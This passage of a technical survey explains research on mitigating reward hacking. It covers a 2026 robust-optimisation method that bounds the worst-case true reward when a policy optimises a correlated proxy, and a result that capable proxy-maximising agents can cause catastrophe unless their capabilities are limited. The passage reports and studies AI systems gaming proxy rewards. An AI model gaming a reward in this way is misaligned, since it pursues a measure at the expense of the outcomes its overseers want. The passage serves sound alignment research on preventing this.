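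Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, turn this into a worst-case problem. They assume that the true reward has correlation r with the proxy and look for the policy that does best under the least favourable such reward. With both rewards scaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one under the reference policy, the gain in true reward over the reference policy is at least

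r P − √(1 − r²) Q.

P is the expected proxy reward of the new policy, and Q measures how far the policy has moved from the reference in ways that don't affect the proxy. If we write r as cos θ, then √(1 − r²) is sin θ, and the formula becomes the guaranteed gain for a circular cone, which is cos θ times the movement along the proxy minus sin θ times the movement perpendicular to it.

Liu and colleagues measure distance differently, however, giving more weight to changes in actions that the reference policy rarely takes. Increasing the frequency of an action by a given amount counts five times as much if the reference policy takes it 1% of the time as it does at 25%. If the reference policy never takes an action, the correlation does not constrain its reward, and the worst case has no lower limit. This is reasonable if the designer's confidence in the proxy comes from watching the reference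 policy, since rare actions then provide little evidence.

Liu and colleagues tested their method on five problems, including traffic control, a pandemic, insulin dosing and the training of a language model. Compared with policies from an earlier method that penalises departures from the reference policy, its policies had better worst-case rewards and broadly similar true rewards. The method is designed to maximise the worst-case reward, which makes its advantage there less surprising.

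The method also needs a value for r, and Liu and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose one. They tried several values for each problem and settled on ones from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin, which correspond to angles of about 73° and 26°. Someone who uses correlations instead of angles therefore still needs to know how wrong the proxy might be.

Another option is to limit what the agent can do. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. But under fairly mild conditions, a small amount of information is enough to specify a proxy whose maximisation improves on the present situation, if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. Early stopping has a similar effect because it limits how far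 the agent can pursue the proxy.
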